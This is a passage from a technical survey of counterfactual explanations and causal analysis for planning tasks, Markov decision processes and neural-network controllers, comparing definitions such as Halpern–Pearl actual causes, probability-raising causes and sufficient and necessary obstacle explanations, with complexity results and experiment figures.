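Excuses aim for any plan at all, and transforms aim for a particular policy. The framework in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* instead lets the user state a property in temporal logic, such as "after the last delivery, the truck returns to the depot". A counterfactual scenario is the planning task closest to the original in which at least one plan (an existential scenario) or every plan (a universal scenario) has this property. A universal scenario must also have at least one plan, because a task without plans would otherwise qualify.

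In the paper's example, a driver is at a coffee shop and a truck is at a depot, with goods to deliver to both the coffee shop and a butcher. The driver cannot walk to the depot, so no plan exists. If the driver starts at the depot instead, at least one plan works, which makes this an existential scenario. If the user also wants the truck to return to the depot in every plan, adding "the truck is at the depot" to the goal ensures this and gives a universal scenario.

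The paper defines three classes of scenario, according to what may change, and determines how hard it is to decide whether a scenario within a given budget exists:

| What may change | A change of size 1 | Existential | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | One fact becomes true or false | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Goal | One state starts or stops counting as a goal state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
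| Preconditions | One action becomes possible or impossible in one state | PSPACE-complete | In NEXP^NP |

PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known algorithm for them can take exponential time. Finding a plan is already this hard. Finding a change to the initial state is no harder, because a program can test the alternatives one by one and needs to remember only the current one. The exception is the universal class for preconditions, where a change can block some plans and make others possible. Its upper limit is NEXP^NP, a much larger class that allows a program to make guesses, run for exponential time and call a solver for NP problems. The problem may turn out to be easier than this limit.

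These are worst-case results, and the paper contains no experiments. They also concern classical planning, which has no probabilities. "Some plan" and "every plan" resemble synthesis and verification for MDPs, but classical planning has no counterpart to a limit such as 0.2 on the probability of rejection. A classical version of the loan procedure would need a separate action for each answer the bank can give, so a plan in which the bank happens to say yes would satisfy an existential scenario. Applying the idea to an MDP would require computing the probability of failure for each changed task, as in numerical model repair. The paper mentions a specification language for probabilistic systems as future work.

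### Who decides what may change?

In all these methods, the answer depends on which changes the user permits and how much weight each one carries. In the delivery example, moving the driver to the depot changes two facts, "the driver is at the coffee shop" and "the driver is at the depot". Changing only the second is a smaller change that also makes the task solvable, but it puts the driver in two places at once.

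Existential scenarios that change the goal have a more basic problem. If some sequence of actions has the desired property, adding its final state to the goal is enough, so the smallest change never has a size above 1. This amounts to declaring success wherever the system stops, which supports Göbelbecker and colleagues' decision not to change goals.

Even when the list of possible changes is sensible, the measure of their size can be bad. The paper's example adds one short phrase to the goal, "the truck is at the depot". But the measure for goals counts states, including those that can never occur, and this phrase excludes thousands of them. Only two of the excluded states can occur after both deliveries, with the truck and driver together at the butcher's or at the coffee shop. Excluding just those two would be a smaller change, so the example is not minimal under the paper's own measure,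 though it is easier to read than the smaller change.

The researchers are aware of the general problem and reply to it in different ways:

- Göbelbecker and colleagues call their cost function "just an estimate", since the planner has no real way to bring about the changed initial state.
- Finkelstein and colleagues concede that suitable mappings can make any policy match any other. They require the user to supply transforms that mean something to the observer.
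- *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* adds plausibility constraints to the desired property, for example that the truck can be in only one place. This does not make the problem harder in the sense of the table. The paper also rules out changes to the effects of actions, because it is rarely possible to make, say, an action that uses up no resources.
- Pozanco and colleagues found that their shielding methods sometimes blocked an action by requiring a block to stand on top of itself. They suggest removing such changes from the permitted list.

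These replies rule out only the absurd answers that somebody has thought of. They do not show that the smallest remaining change is the right one. One can test this by introducing known errors and checking whether a minimal repair identifies them.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, report such a test on 12 standard planning domains with randomly added or missing preconditions and effects. Given plans that should work and plans that should fail, the repair program finds the fewest changes that make each plan work or fail as it should. On average, only 69% of its changes were among the true corrections, and it found only 41% of the true corrections. They explain that the true correction need not be the smallest, and that the program chooses arbitrarily between equally small repairs. More example plans should help with both problems,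 but these have to be written by hand.

A person would do better by reading the names, since an action called "unload" presumably should not require an empty truck. Language models can use the names too. GLM 5.2, the best of the open-weight models in the test, was given the faulty description but no example plans. It scored 0.87 on a measure that combines the two percentages, against 0.49 for the minimal repairs. (The domains are public, so the model may have seen the correct versions in training.) But its repairs got only 82% of the example plans right, whereas the minimal repairs get all of them right by construction. When the models were also given the example plans, the best result was 92%.

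A change must therefore meet two separate requirements, being probable and being sufficient, as Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*. In one of their test domains, a traveller cannot reach a city because some bus or taxi services are missing. They regard new services between neighbouring cities as reasonable, but a search for the fewest changes would add one direct service across the whole map instead of two or three short ones. GPT-4, the strongest model in their tests, made 399 of 564 unsolvable tasks solvable, but only 136 of those answers were reasonable. They recommend checking a language model's suggestions with a program that validates plans, which would at least reject changes that do not work.

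None of this settles which part of the task to change. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) surveyed the field in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* and found very few systems that combine even two kinds of change, and little support for comparing them. In their example, a delivery truck has used more fuel than expected. It could deliver only one of its two packages or unload both at a point on the way, or someone could build a more direct road. Each of these may be the smallest change of its kind, but comparing a new road with a missing package requires someone to decide what each is worth.

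## When a minimal change identifies a cause

Someone who has to find a fault or assign blame needs to know what caused a failure, but a change that would have prevented the failure may have little to do with its cause. For example, a more direct road might have let the truck deliver both packages, but hardly anyone would say that the missing road caused the fuel shortage. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a cause that one can test on a model, but they can lead to different conclusions even in a case as simple as one client's rejection.

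### The but-for test and actual causes

The simplest test, the but-for test from law, is whether the failure would have happened without the suspected cause. Any change that would have prevented the failure on a particular run passes this test, provided we know how the random events in that run would have affected the alternative. The smallest such change is therefore a but-for cause, though there may be others.

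The but-for test goes wrong when two defects were each enough to cause the failure. Suppose an application has no payslip and no valid signature, and the bank rejects any application that lacks either. Adding the payslip alone would not have prevented the rejection, and neither would signing the form alone. Neither defect is therefore a but-for cause, although the rejection had a cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if

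- the facts and the outcome all occurred;
- changing these facts, while holding some other facts as they actually were, would have prevented the outcome;
- no smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The two defects together are then the cause, and each is part of it. (Earlier versions could also hold other facts at values they did not actually have, and they count each defect as a cause by itself.)

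Holding facts fixed makes a difference when one sufficient cause pre-empts another. Suppose a client quits at Rework, and a strict reviewer would have turned down the resubmission anyway. Two rules describe the situation:

- The bank turns down a resubmission if the client resubmits and the reviewer is strict.
- The client ends up rejected if the client quits or the bank turns down a resubmission.

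Quitting fails the but-for test, because a client who resubmitted would still have been rejected. But the bank never actually turned down a resubmission. If that fact is held fixed and only the quitting changes, the client is not rejected, so quitting is an actual cause. The reviewer's strictness is not an actual cause, because a client who quits is rejected however lenient the reviewer is.

This seems right as an account of what happened, but it would be bad advice, because the client would not have got the loan by resubmitting. If only these two facts can change, the client must resubmit and the reviewer must be lenient to prevent the rejection. The smallest change that prevents the rejection therefore alters a fact that did not cause it.

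### Closest runs that avoid the suspected cause

*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* defines causes through similar runs instead of fixed facts, following Lewis's account of counterfactuals. It uses transition systems, which list the possible transitions without their probabilities. A set C of states on an observed run is a cause of the failure if

- at least one run avoids C;
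- among the runs that avoid C, all those closest to the observed run also avoid the failure.

In the paper's example, a driver going north on a highway takes exit B, drives straight east through a town and gets stuck in a traffic jam on access road B. The closest runs that avoid exit B leave the highway one exit earlier or later and then go straight east. Both avoid the jam, so taking exit B was a cause of getting stuck. It was not a necessary condition, because a driver could take another exit and still reach access road B by turning in the town.

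The paper considers three distances between runs:

- The prefix distance is 2⁻ⁿ if the runs share their first n states.
- The Hamming distance counts the positions at which the labels of the states differ. If one run is longer, each extra state adds 1.
- The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of labels one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into the other.

The loan procedure shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the impatient client goes from Start to Application to Rework and then quits. Only three of this client's possible runs avoid Rework. If every state has its own label, their distances from the observed run are:

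| Run that avoids Rework | Prefix | Hamming | Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, Application, loan granted | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Start, Error, Rejected | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Start, Error, Consultation, Rejected | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Under the prefix distance, the closest run ends with a loan, so Rework was a cause. Under the other two distances, at least one of the closest runs ends in rejection, so Rework was not a cause. The paper also gives an example of the opposite, where a set of states is a cause under the Hamming distance but not under the prefix distance, so neither of these two is stricter than the other.

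For the loan, the prefix distance gives the more sensible answer, because a client who asks what would have happened without the request for rework presumably means with everything before it unchanged. The paper recommends this distance when nothing is known about what the labels mean. It considers the Hamming distance suitable for systems that move through fixed stages, and the Levenshtein distance for runs that may skip or repeat actions. It leaves experiments on which distance works best in which situation to future work.

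A computer can check a suspected cause C in polynomial time under all three distances. For the prefix distance, it finds the last point on the observed run from which C was still avoidable, then checks whether any continuation from there that avoids C reaches the failure. For the other two, it removes C from the model and gives each step a weight equal to the distance it adds. C is a cause if the minimum total weight of a path to the failure is greater than the minimum for a path to any end state. For Rework and the Hamming distance, both minimums are 2, so Rework fails the test.

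The paper also proves that if each variable has only two values, every but-for cause corresponds to a cause under the Hamming distance. With more values the definitions can differ, because the but-for test needs only one alternative value that prevents the outcome, while the closest-run test requires all the closest alternatives to prevent it. An appendix extends the result to actual causes, but its method restores the held facts only after computing all the other values. In the example with the strict reviewer, if rejection is a variable of the model, it has already been recomputed as true by then, so quitting no longer counts as a cause by itself.

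The paper leaves open how to find a useful cause, which is harder than checking a given one. It suggests that a cause might be better if avoiding it requires only a small change to the observed run. But under the prefix and Hamming distances, the states immediately before the failure always rank best by this criterion. The explanation for a client's rejection would then be that the client was one step away from rejection, which is not useful.

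### Causes of a losing policy

The same paper defines what causes a policy to lose a game without chance, in which an opponent makes some of the moves. A set C of states is a cause of the loss if the policy can lose after reaching C, some other policy can always avoid C, and every policy that avoids C with the least change from the original wins.

A cause of this kind leads to a repair. One removes C from the game, computes a winning policy for what remains, and lists the decisions where that policy differs from the losing one. The paper calls this list an explanation, and computing it takes polynomial time. The list may include unnecessary changes. In one of the paper's games, changing the decisions in two states gives a winning policy, but changing only one of them would have been enough.

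An explanation is minimal if its changes lead to a winning policy that is as close as possible to the losing one. How hard this is to check depends on the distance between policies:

| Distance between two policies | Checking a cause | Checking that an explanation is minimal |
|---|---|---|
| How early their possible plays diverge | Polynomial | Not studied |
| Number of states where they decide differently (d₀) | Polynomial if the game has no loops | coNP-complete |
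| Largest number of such states on a single play | Left open | Not polynomial unless P = NP |

The coNP result means that a single winning policy with fewer changes proves an explanation is not minimal, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can rule out such a policy. This is consistent with the result of Gaillard and colleagues that finding the fewest changes is NP-complete. For the third distance, finding the closest winning policy takes only polynomial time if the game can never return to an earlier state under the losing policy.

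### States that raise the probability of failure

When chance plays a part, a cause may make the failure more likely without guaranteeing it. *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022) gives two definitions of such a cause. Let F be the failure and C a set of states that a run can visit before F.

- C is a global cause if Pr(F | the run reaches C) > Pr(F) under every policy that can reach C.
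- C is a strict cause if, for each state c in C, Pr(F | c is the first state of C on the run) > Pr(F) under every policy for which this can happen.

Every strict cause is also a global cause, but some global causes are not strict. In one of their examples, the overall probability of failure is 1/2. A run reaches state c₁ with probability 1/3 and then always fails, or reaches c₂ with probability 1/3 and then fails with probability 1/4. A run that reaches either state fails with probability 5/8, so the two together are a global cause, but they are not a strict cause because reaching c₂ lowers the probability of failure. The strict definition suits someone looking for states to avoid, while the global one suits someone who cannot tell the states apart, such as an operator with limited sensors.

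The requirement to cover every policy is very demanding. The loan procedure has no cause of either kind, because a client can always consult an adviser and then quit. For any suspected state, there is a policy that usually does this but occasionally reaches the state and, from there, maximizes the chance of getting the loan. Under that policy, reaching the state makes the loan more likely. Baier and colleagues suggest considering only policies that follow certain rules.

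Whether Application is a cause depends on whether clients can quit. If they never can, it is a cause, because an ordinary application fails with probability 0.1, while the overall probability of failure is at most 0.096 under any policy. If they can quit, it is not a cause, because reaching Application lowers the impatient client's probability of failure from 0.411 to 0.38. The drop occurs mainly because a client who reaches Application has avoided an error in the form.

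For the same client, Consultation counts as a cause because the client always quits after seeing an adviser. But the adviser is not to blame, and a consultation would help a client who then applied. The definition compares runs under one policy, so it does not show what would happen if the client acted differently.

In *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022) test an action by making two copies of the model, one that forces the action and one that forbids it. When a run reaches the state where the choice arises, it enters each copy with probability 1/2. For quitting at Rework, the probability of rejection is 1 in the copy that forces quitting and 0.2 in the copy that forbids it. Quitting raises the probability of rejection because 1 is above the average of 0.6. This method does not work if a run can return to the state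 where the choice arises.

Checking a strict cause takes polynomial time. For each suspected state, the algorithm in the same paper compares two numbers:

- the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from that state;
- the highest probability of failure from the initial state, for policies that make failure as unlikely as possible once they reach the suspected state.

The state passes if the first number is higher than the second. If they are equal, it passes only if no policy that achieves the second number can reach the state. For Application without quitting, the numbers are 0.1 and 0.096.

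Checking a global cause appears to be harder. The 2022 conference paper gives an algorithm that uses polynomial space, and the extended version shows that the problem is in coNP by using quadratic inequalities to describe a policy that violates the condition. Nobody seems to have proved that the problem is hard. Trying only policies that never randomise is not enough, because a mixture of two policies can violate the condition even when neither does alone. For a Markov chain, both kinds of cause can be checked in polynomial time.

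### How much of the failure a cause accounts for

A state can raise the probability of failure and still have little to do with most failures. Baier and colleagues therefore treat a cause as a prediction. A run that reaches C counts as a warning that it will fail, and standard statistics measure how good the warnings are:

- Precision is the share of runs through C that fail.
- Recall is the share of failures that come after a visit to C.
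- The coverage ratio is the probability of failing after a visit to C, divided by the probability of failing without one.
- The f-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

For an MDP, recall, coverage ratio and f-score take their worst value over all policies. For the impatient client they are:

| Cause | Precision | Recall | Coverage ratio | f-score |
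|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Error | 1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Rework | 0.76 | 0.88 | 7.2 | 0.81 |
| Error and Rework | 0.78 | 1 | infinite | 0.88 |

The recall of a single state is what Brázdil and colleagues call its importance. An error always leads this client to rejection, but only about one in eight rejections begins with an error. A bank with money for one improvement should look at Rework first.

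All these measures take polynomial time to compute for a given cause. Finding the strict cause with the best recall, which also has the best coverage ratio, takes polynomial time too. Deciding whether a global cause with a given recall exists is NP-hard.

### Searching for probabilistic actual causes

The philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn extended the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation to chance. Unlike the definition of probability-raising causes, this one holds some other facts fixed. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) presents algorithms that search for such causes in Markov chains without loops. A condition on states is a cause if the failure is more probable in the actual scenario, where the condition occurs, than in any alternative scenario where the fixed facts are the same but the condition does not occur.

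In their example, a car must climb out of a valley while noise disturbs its movement. From its initial state, it moves with probability 0.5 to a state with position 0.3, velocity 0.01 and the engine pushing forward. The probability of passing through this state and then failing is 0.345. The probability of failing without passing through it is 0.15, so the state is a cause. With no facts held fixed, the test is whether the coverage ratio is above 1.

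The paper's general formula differs slightly from this calculation. It uses the whole probability of reaching the suspected cause, here 0.5, as long as failure is still possible afterwards. Suppose 90% of runs visit a state and only 1% of those fail, while half of the remaining runs fail. Under the formula, this state would count as a cause because 0.9 is above 0.05, even though visiting it makes failure much less likely. The earlier calculation would instead use 0.009, the probability of visiting the state and then failing, which is below 0.05, so the state would not count as a cause.

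The basic algorithm encodes the chain, the failure and the definition as logical and arithmetical constraints, in which the unknown is the set of states that make up the cause. It then passes the constraints to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them.

For larger chains, the researchers first merge similar states:

1. Group the states by a few conditions, such as whether the position is at least 0.4. Each group becomes one state of an MDP, with one action for every original state in it.
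2. Look for a cause whose lowest possible probability in the actual scenario is above the highest possible probability in the alternatives. Any cause that passes is also a cause in the original chain.
3. If there is none, split the group with the most actions, or the one with the widest range of failure probabilities, and search again.

In the car example, the first grouping combines three states whose probabilities of failure range from 0.2 to 0.9. The lowest probability of failing through this group is 0.1, which is below 0.15, so the result is inconclusive, but splitting the group reveals the cause.

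Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested both algorithms on this car, a lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot simulator. The table gives the times for the largest chain of each kind, with groups split by their range of failure probabilities:

| Model | States | Solver alone | With merged states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 27,547 | 18 s | 1.2 s |
| Lunar Lander | 47,915 | 39 s | 9.9 s |
| F-16, reaching a speed | 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
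| F-16, reaching an altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

Merging usually saves time, but a poor choice of groups can add more time than it saves. On a lander with 5,670 states, splitting the group with the most actions took 18.6 seconds, compared with 6.6 for the solver alone. The F-16 chains took longest because they are deep, with few branches at each step.

In one F-16 run, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet. The solver identified a state at 1,293 feet from which failure was certain. In a similar state at 1,241 feet, the probability of failure was only 0.19. The researchers explain that the aircraft had climbed quickly, so the autopilot corrected sharply with the elevator and broke the G-force limit. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers supplied most of it themselves. The solver returned five readings, including a G-force already at −1.4, so its answer describes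 the start of the failure more than its cause.

The experiments are also better evidence about the algorithms' speed than about the causes of failures. The simulators are deterministic, so the researchers added noise and drew the transition probabilities at random. They did not introduce known faults to test whether the algorithms would find them.

The extension of these algorithms to MDPs is left to future work. Fixing the policy turns an MDP without loops into a chain that the algorithms can handle, but the policy's decisions then become ordinary transitions. Treating decisions as possible causes would require a rule for which other policies count as alternatives, and considering all of them may leave no causes at all, as in the loan procedure. The minimal robust interventions of Lally and colleagues concern the actions of a single MDP run, but they do not hold selected facts fixed.

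### Verdicts on one rejected client

The impatient client who quit at Rework makes it possible to compare the definitions. The last column applies the calculation from the car example.

| State | Closest runs, prefix | Closest runs, Hamming or Levenshtein | Raises the probability of failure | More failures with it than without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | No | No | No (0.38 against 0.411) | Yes (0.361 against 0.05) |
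| Rework | Yes | No | Yes (0.76 against 0.411) | Yes (0.361 against 0.05) |
| Error | Not on this run | Not on this run | Yes (1 against 0.411) | No (0.05 against 0.361) |
| Consultation | Not on this run | Not on this run | Yes (1 against 0.411) | No (0.01 against 0.401) |

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bank's request for rework and the client's quitting are both actual causes. The client would have received the loan without the request. Quitting counts as a cause even if the bank would have rejected the resubmission.

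Application passes only the last test, and passes it because nearly every client of this type goes through that state. A test that compares the number of failures with and without a state will favour states that most runs visit. The tests in the two columns on the right also concern clients of this type in general. They can identify Error as a cause of rejection, but it can't explain why a client who never made an error was rejected.

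The smallest change to this client's policy that met the limit of 0.2 was at Rework, which is also a cause under most of the definitions, but this agreement depends on the limit. With a limit of 0.1, changing the decision at Rework alone is not enough. At least two decisions have to change, so that the client sees an adviser first and applies afterwards. This avoids most of the failures by bypassing Rework, where the decision stays the same. One of the two changed decisions is at Consultation, a state this client never reached.

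## The smallest change to the surroundings or inputs of a learned controller

The tests for causes in the previous section start from an explicit model. No such model exists for a car steered by a neural network, because the network's parameters do not show how it will react to a scene and no list could cover all the scenes it may meet. Engineers usually have a simulator, though, so they can change the scene, run the car again and see whether it still crashes.

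Wachter and colleagues asked a similar question about classifiers. If the simulator is deterministic, testing a change is as easy as with a classifier and requires no assumptions about chance events. The difficulty is the number of possible changes. A scene with 19 obstacles has 524,288 versions if each obstacle can only be kept or removed, and infinitely many if obstacles can also be repositioned. The methods below therefore test a small share of the changes and return the best one they find.

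### Sufficient and necessary explanations

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, work with a simulated car that has learned to drive along a track without hitting obstacles. After a crash, an engineer may want to make it happen again in order to study it, or may want to prevent it. They argue that each purpose needs its own kind of explanation:

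- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone.
- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome.

"Minimal" again means that no smaller part of the set would do, not that the set is the smallest possible.

In the paper's example, the car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, but removing 3 alone does not. Obstacles 1 and 3 are therefore a necessary explanation, although they would not cause the crash by themselves. The earlier example of the loan application without a payslip or a signature had the same structure. Since obstacles do not influence each other, a necessary explanation is an actual cause in the sense of the previous section.

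An engineer can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and vary everything else to produce more crashes of the same kind, which is useful when crashes are rare. But the engineer cannot tell from that set how to prevent the crash, and Yaacov and colleagues stress that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other. The deduction fails because an extra obstacle may make the car swerve away from danger. If adding an obstacle never prevented a crash, a necessary explanation would be any minimal set with at least one obstacle from every sufficient explanation.

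Both definitions depend on what counts as the same crash. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in an earlier study of sufficient explanations, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*. In one of their scenes, the car still crashes without the second obstacle, but in a different place. The remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash, so the researchers treat crashes into different obstacles as different failures. They also exclude obstacles that the car never observed, since an obstacle further down the track cannot have influenced it.

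Under this rule, a set is a necessary explanation if the car no longer fails in the same way without it. A car that misses obstacle 6 and then hits obstacle 9 meets this condition, so an engineer who wants the car to reach the end of the track has to check separately that it does.

### Searching by responsibility

To decide which obstacles to try first, Yaacov and colleagues use the degree of responsibility, a measure that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern introduced in 2004. The responsibility of an obstacle is

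1 / (size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it),

or 0 if no necessary explanation contains it. In the example, obstacles 1 and 3 each have a responsibility of ½. Obstacle 6 has a responsibility of 1, because the car cannot hit an obstacle that is not there. That explanation is of no interest, so in the experiments the obstacle that the car hits always stays in place.

Computing responsibility exactly is as hard as finding the explanations, so the algorithm estimates it:

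1. Run the simulator 50 times, each time without a random selection of the obstacles that the car observed.
2. List the selections whose removal changed the outcome, and delete any that contain a smaller one on the list.
3. Give each obstacle an estimate of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining selection that includes it.
4. Remove the obstacle with the highest estimate, then the top two, then the top three, until the outcome changes.
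5. Search this group for the smallest part of it that still changes the outcome.

Poor estimates slow the search but do not make it wrong. In the worst case, step 4 removes every movable obstacle, and Yaacov and colleagues assume that this always prevents the crash.

They compared the algorithm with an exhaustive search that tries single obstacles first, then pairs, and so on. The scenes had 15 to 19 obstacles and came from two simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive. The algorithm needed fewer runs for every track and number of obstacles, but the reduction varied widely. On one track it cut the number of runs from 447 to 97, and on another only from 340 to 324.

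Without step 5, the explanations would be much larger than necessary. In Elimelech and colleagues' earlier tests on sufficient explanations, scenes with 15 obstacles had a median smallest explanation of three. With 200 sampled runs, the algorithm without step 5 used 207 runs in total and returned a median of 7.5 obstacles. With step 5, it found the smallest explanation in every case and used 399 runs, against 1,152 for the exhaustive search. But with only 100 sampled runs, it needed 1,261, more than the exhaustive search. Fewer samples can produce a poorer ranking, which makes the group in step 4 larger, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional obstacle.

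### Small moves instead of removals

Like the distance d₀ for policies, responsibility ignores the size of each change, which here is how far an obstacle has to move. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the number of obstacles with a distance d between the original scene and the changed one. An obstacle's responsibility is then 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance to the closest scene that changes the outcome and in which that obstacle is one of those that had to move.

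In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles is enough, so all five have a responsibility of 1 under the old definition. The new one separates them:

| Obstacle | Removal | Distance-weighted | In the sufficient explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | Yes |

A value of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.11, and 0.36 to a distance of about 1.8. The three obstacles that need the smallest changes are also those that reproduce the crash by themselves. This ranking generally led to a sufficient explanation in fewer simulation runs than the old ranking, though it uses changes that avoid the crash to find obstacles that cause it. Yaacov and colleagues explain that crashes are rare among randomly changed scenes, so examples without one are easier to collect.

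### The comparison with DeCaF and random search

A necessary explanation shows which obstacles to change, but not how far to move them. To find the distance, Yaacov and colleagues first use a third of their simulation runs to find necessary explanations. In each remaining run, they pick one at random and move only its obstacles. The result is the closest scene that avoids the crash.

They compared this with two other methods. One is a random search that perturbs the original scene without first looking for the obstacles that matter. The other is DeCaF, from Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*. They designed it for systems whose inputs are signals that vary over time. In their example, a car's engine must stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute, and the test input consists of seven values for the throttle and three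 for the brake. DeCaF

1. searches for inputs that violate the requirement or come close to it, and records which of them fail;
2. trains a model to predict from an input whether the system will fail;
3. proposes inputs close to the failing one that should pass;
4. runs these in the simulator to check.

In the engine example, changing two throttle values and one brake value was enough. DeCaF then summarises the successful changes as a rule, such as keeping the throttle at or below 54.5 for the first seven seconds.

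The most successful version takes its proposals from the nearest passing examples in the data. In tests on three systems, it found a change that worked for 82% of failures on average. These changes were often larger than necessary. When Ghazal and colleagues restored the inputs one at a time to their original values, the failure returned in only 55% of cases on average. On two of the three systems, this version changed every value of the signals. Copying a passing example makes that likely, because two examples rarely share any values. About 29% of new inputs that followed the rules still failed.

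On the obstacle tracks, each method had 400 simulation runs per crash. In LiteRacer, the method based on necessary explanations and the random search avoided the crash every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but the method based on necessary explanations had the highest success rate throughout. With only 200 runs per crash on the straight MetaDrive track, it found a solution for 80% of crashes, compared with 44% for random search and 36% for DeCaF.

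The next table gives averages over the tracks for scenes with 19 obstacles and 400 runs:

| | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, LiteRacer | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Distance, MetaDrive | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Minutes, LiteRacer | 13 | 20 | 13 |
| Minutes, MetaDrive | 11 | 15 | 10 |

Necessary explanations led to a closer scene than DeCaF in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. The distances cover only crashes that all three methods avoided, so the MetaDrive distances probably come from the easier cases.

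In LiteRacer, random search also always succeeded, so avoiding the crash is easy there and the distance is more informative. The distance result supports first finding the few obstacles that matter. The comparison is less fair to DeCaF, which needs data to train its model. In DeCaF's own tests, collecting the data for a single requirement could take up to 15,000 simulations. As with necessary explanations, the success rate measures only whether the car avoids the original crash, not whether it reaches the end of the track.

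### Other actions in the last few steps

Moving an obstacle helps an engineer who designs a test track, but a driver on a real road cannot choose where the other cars are. For the driver, the question is which actions would have avoided the collision. The k-change program answers this question for an MDP with known probabilities. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) needs only a simulator and a function that indicates whether a state is a failure. It takes the last k actions before the failure and searches for a similar sequence that avoids it.

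ACTER first records everything random that the agent did not control in the observed run, such as the behaviour of other cars. An alternative sequence of actions is a valid counterfactual only if it avoids the failure when all of this stays the same. ACTER then reruns the sequence with new random events to estimate how often it would work in general, which is more relevant to future drives.

Holding the simulator's random events fixed needs no Gumbel-max assumption, but it does not settle which causal model is right. The simulator's code determines how each random number affects the result of each action, so the simulator is itself one particular causal model.

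Among valid sequences, ACTER looks for good values on four objectives:

| Objective | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Average size of the change to an action |
| Sparsity | Number of changed actions |
| Certainty | How often the sequence avoids the failure under new random events |
| Recency | Whether the changes come late in the sequence, which people tend to prefer |

If actions are discrete, proximity is only the share of changed actions, so it duplicates sparsity.

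The search uses NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm. It starts from slightly altered copies of the failed sequence, then repeatedly combines and mutates them. From each generation, it keeps the sequences that no other sequence beats on every objective, and prefers those that differ most from the rest. The user receives several alternatives, some with fewer changes and others that work more reliably.

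Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on a highway simulator, where the failure was a collision, and on a simulated farm, where it was the death of a tomato plant. For comparison, they adapted five methods that pick out an important moment in a run, and tried random alternative actions at that moment. ACTER found a solution for 89% of 247 collisions, while the best of the five found one for 53%. ACTER also found a solution for all 62 dead plants, although two of the simpler methods found one for at least 90%. On the highway, ACTER changed an average of about 1.5 of the last five actions, while the other methods always changed one.

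In the highway test, ACTER's solutions avoided the collision in 85% of runs with new random events, compared with 76% for the best alternative. Gajcin and Dusparic state that ACTER was the most robust method in both tests, but for the farm test they report a value of 0 for every method that found a solution. Taken at face value, this means none of the solutions would have saved the plant in different weather.

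An exhaustive search could have found the size of the smallest change on the highway. The car has five possible actions and ACTER covers five steps, which gives 3,125 sequences. Only 180 of them differ from the original in one or two actions, fewer than the roughly 250 candidates that ACTER examines. Trying all 3,125 would also have shown whether any solution exists for the 11% of collisions where ACTER found none. An evolutionary search makes more sense for long runs or continuous actions, where listing every sequence is impossible.

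It is not clear that people learn from these sequences. Gajcin and Dusparic showed 60 participants ten crashes each. Half saw ACTER's alternative actions, and the other half saw only which action should have been different. When asked to correct new crashes, the first group succeeded in 17.0% of cases and the second in 18.5%, but the first group felt more confident.

### Nearby states that lead to another action

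One can also leave the run as it is and ask in what situation the agent would have acted differently, for example when the car would have braked. This is closer to the backtracking reading from the introduction. For classifiers, an alternative input usually counts as "nearby" if few features change. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) point out in *RACCER* that this can mislead in a sequential task, because two states may differ in a single feature, such as which side of a wall a robot is on, and still be many steps apart.

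RACCER therefore searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from the current state to one where the agent chooses the desired action. It scores each sequence on three properties, where lower is better:

- reachability, the number of actions in A;
- fidelity, 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would choose all the actions in A;
- stochastic certainty, 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses the desired action at the end, given that A may lead to different states.

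Fidelity excludes situations that the agent would never get into. If the agent always picks up the blue key, an explanation based on what it would do with the red one is misleading. Each additional action also makes the whole sequence less probable, so a long sequence is penalised both for its length and for its lower fidelity.

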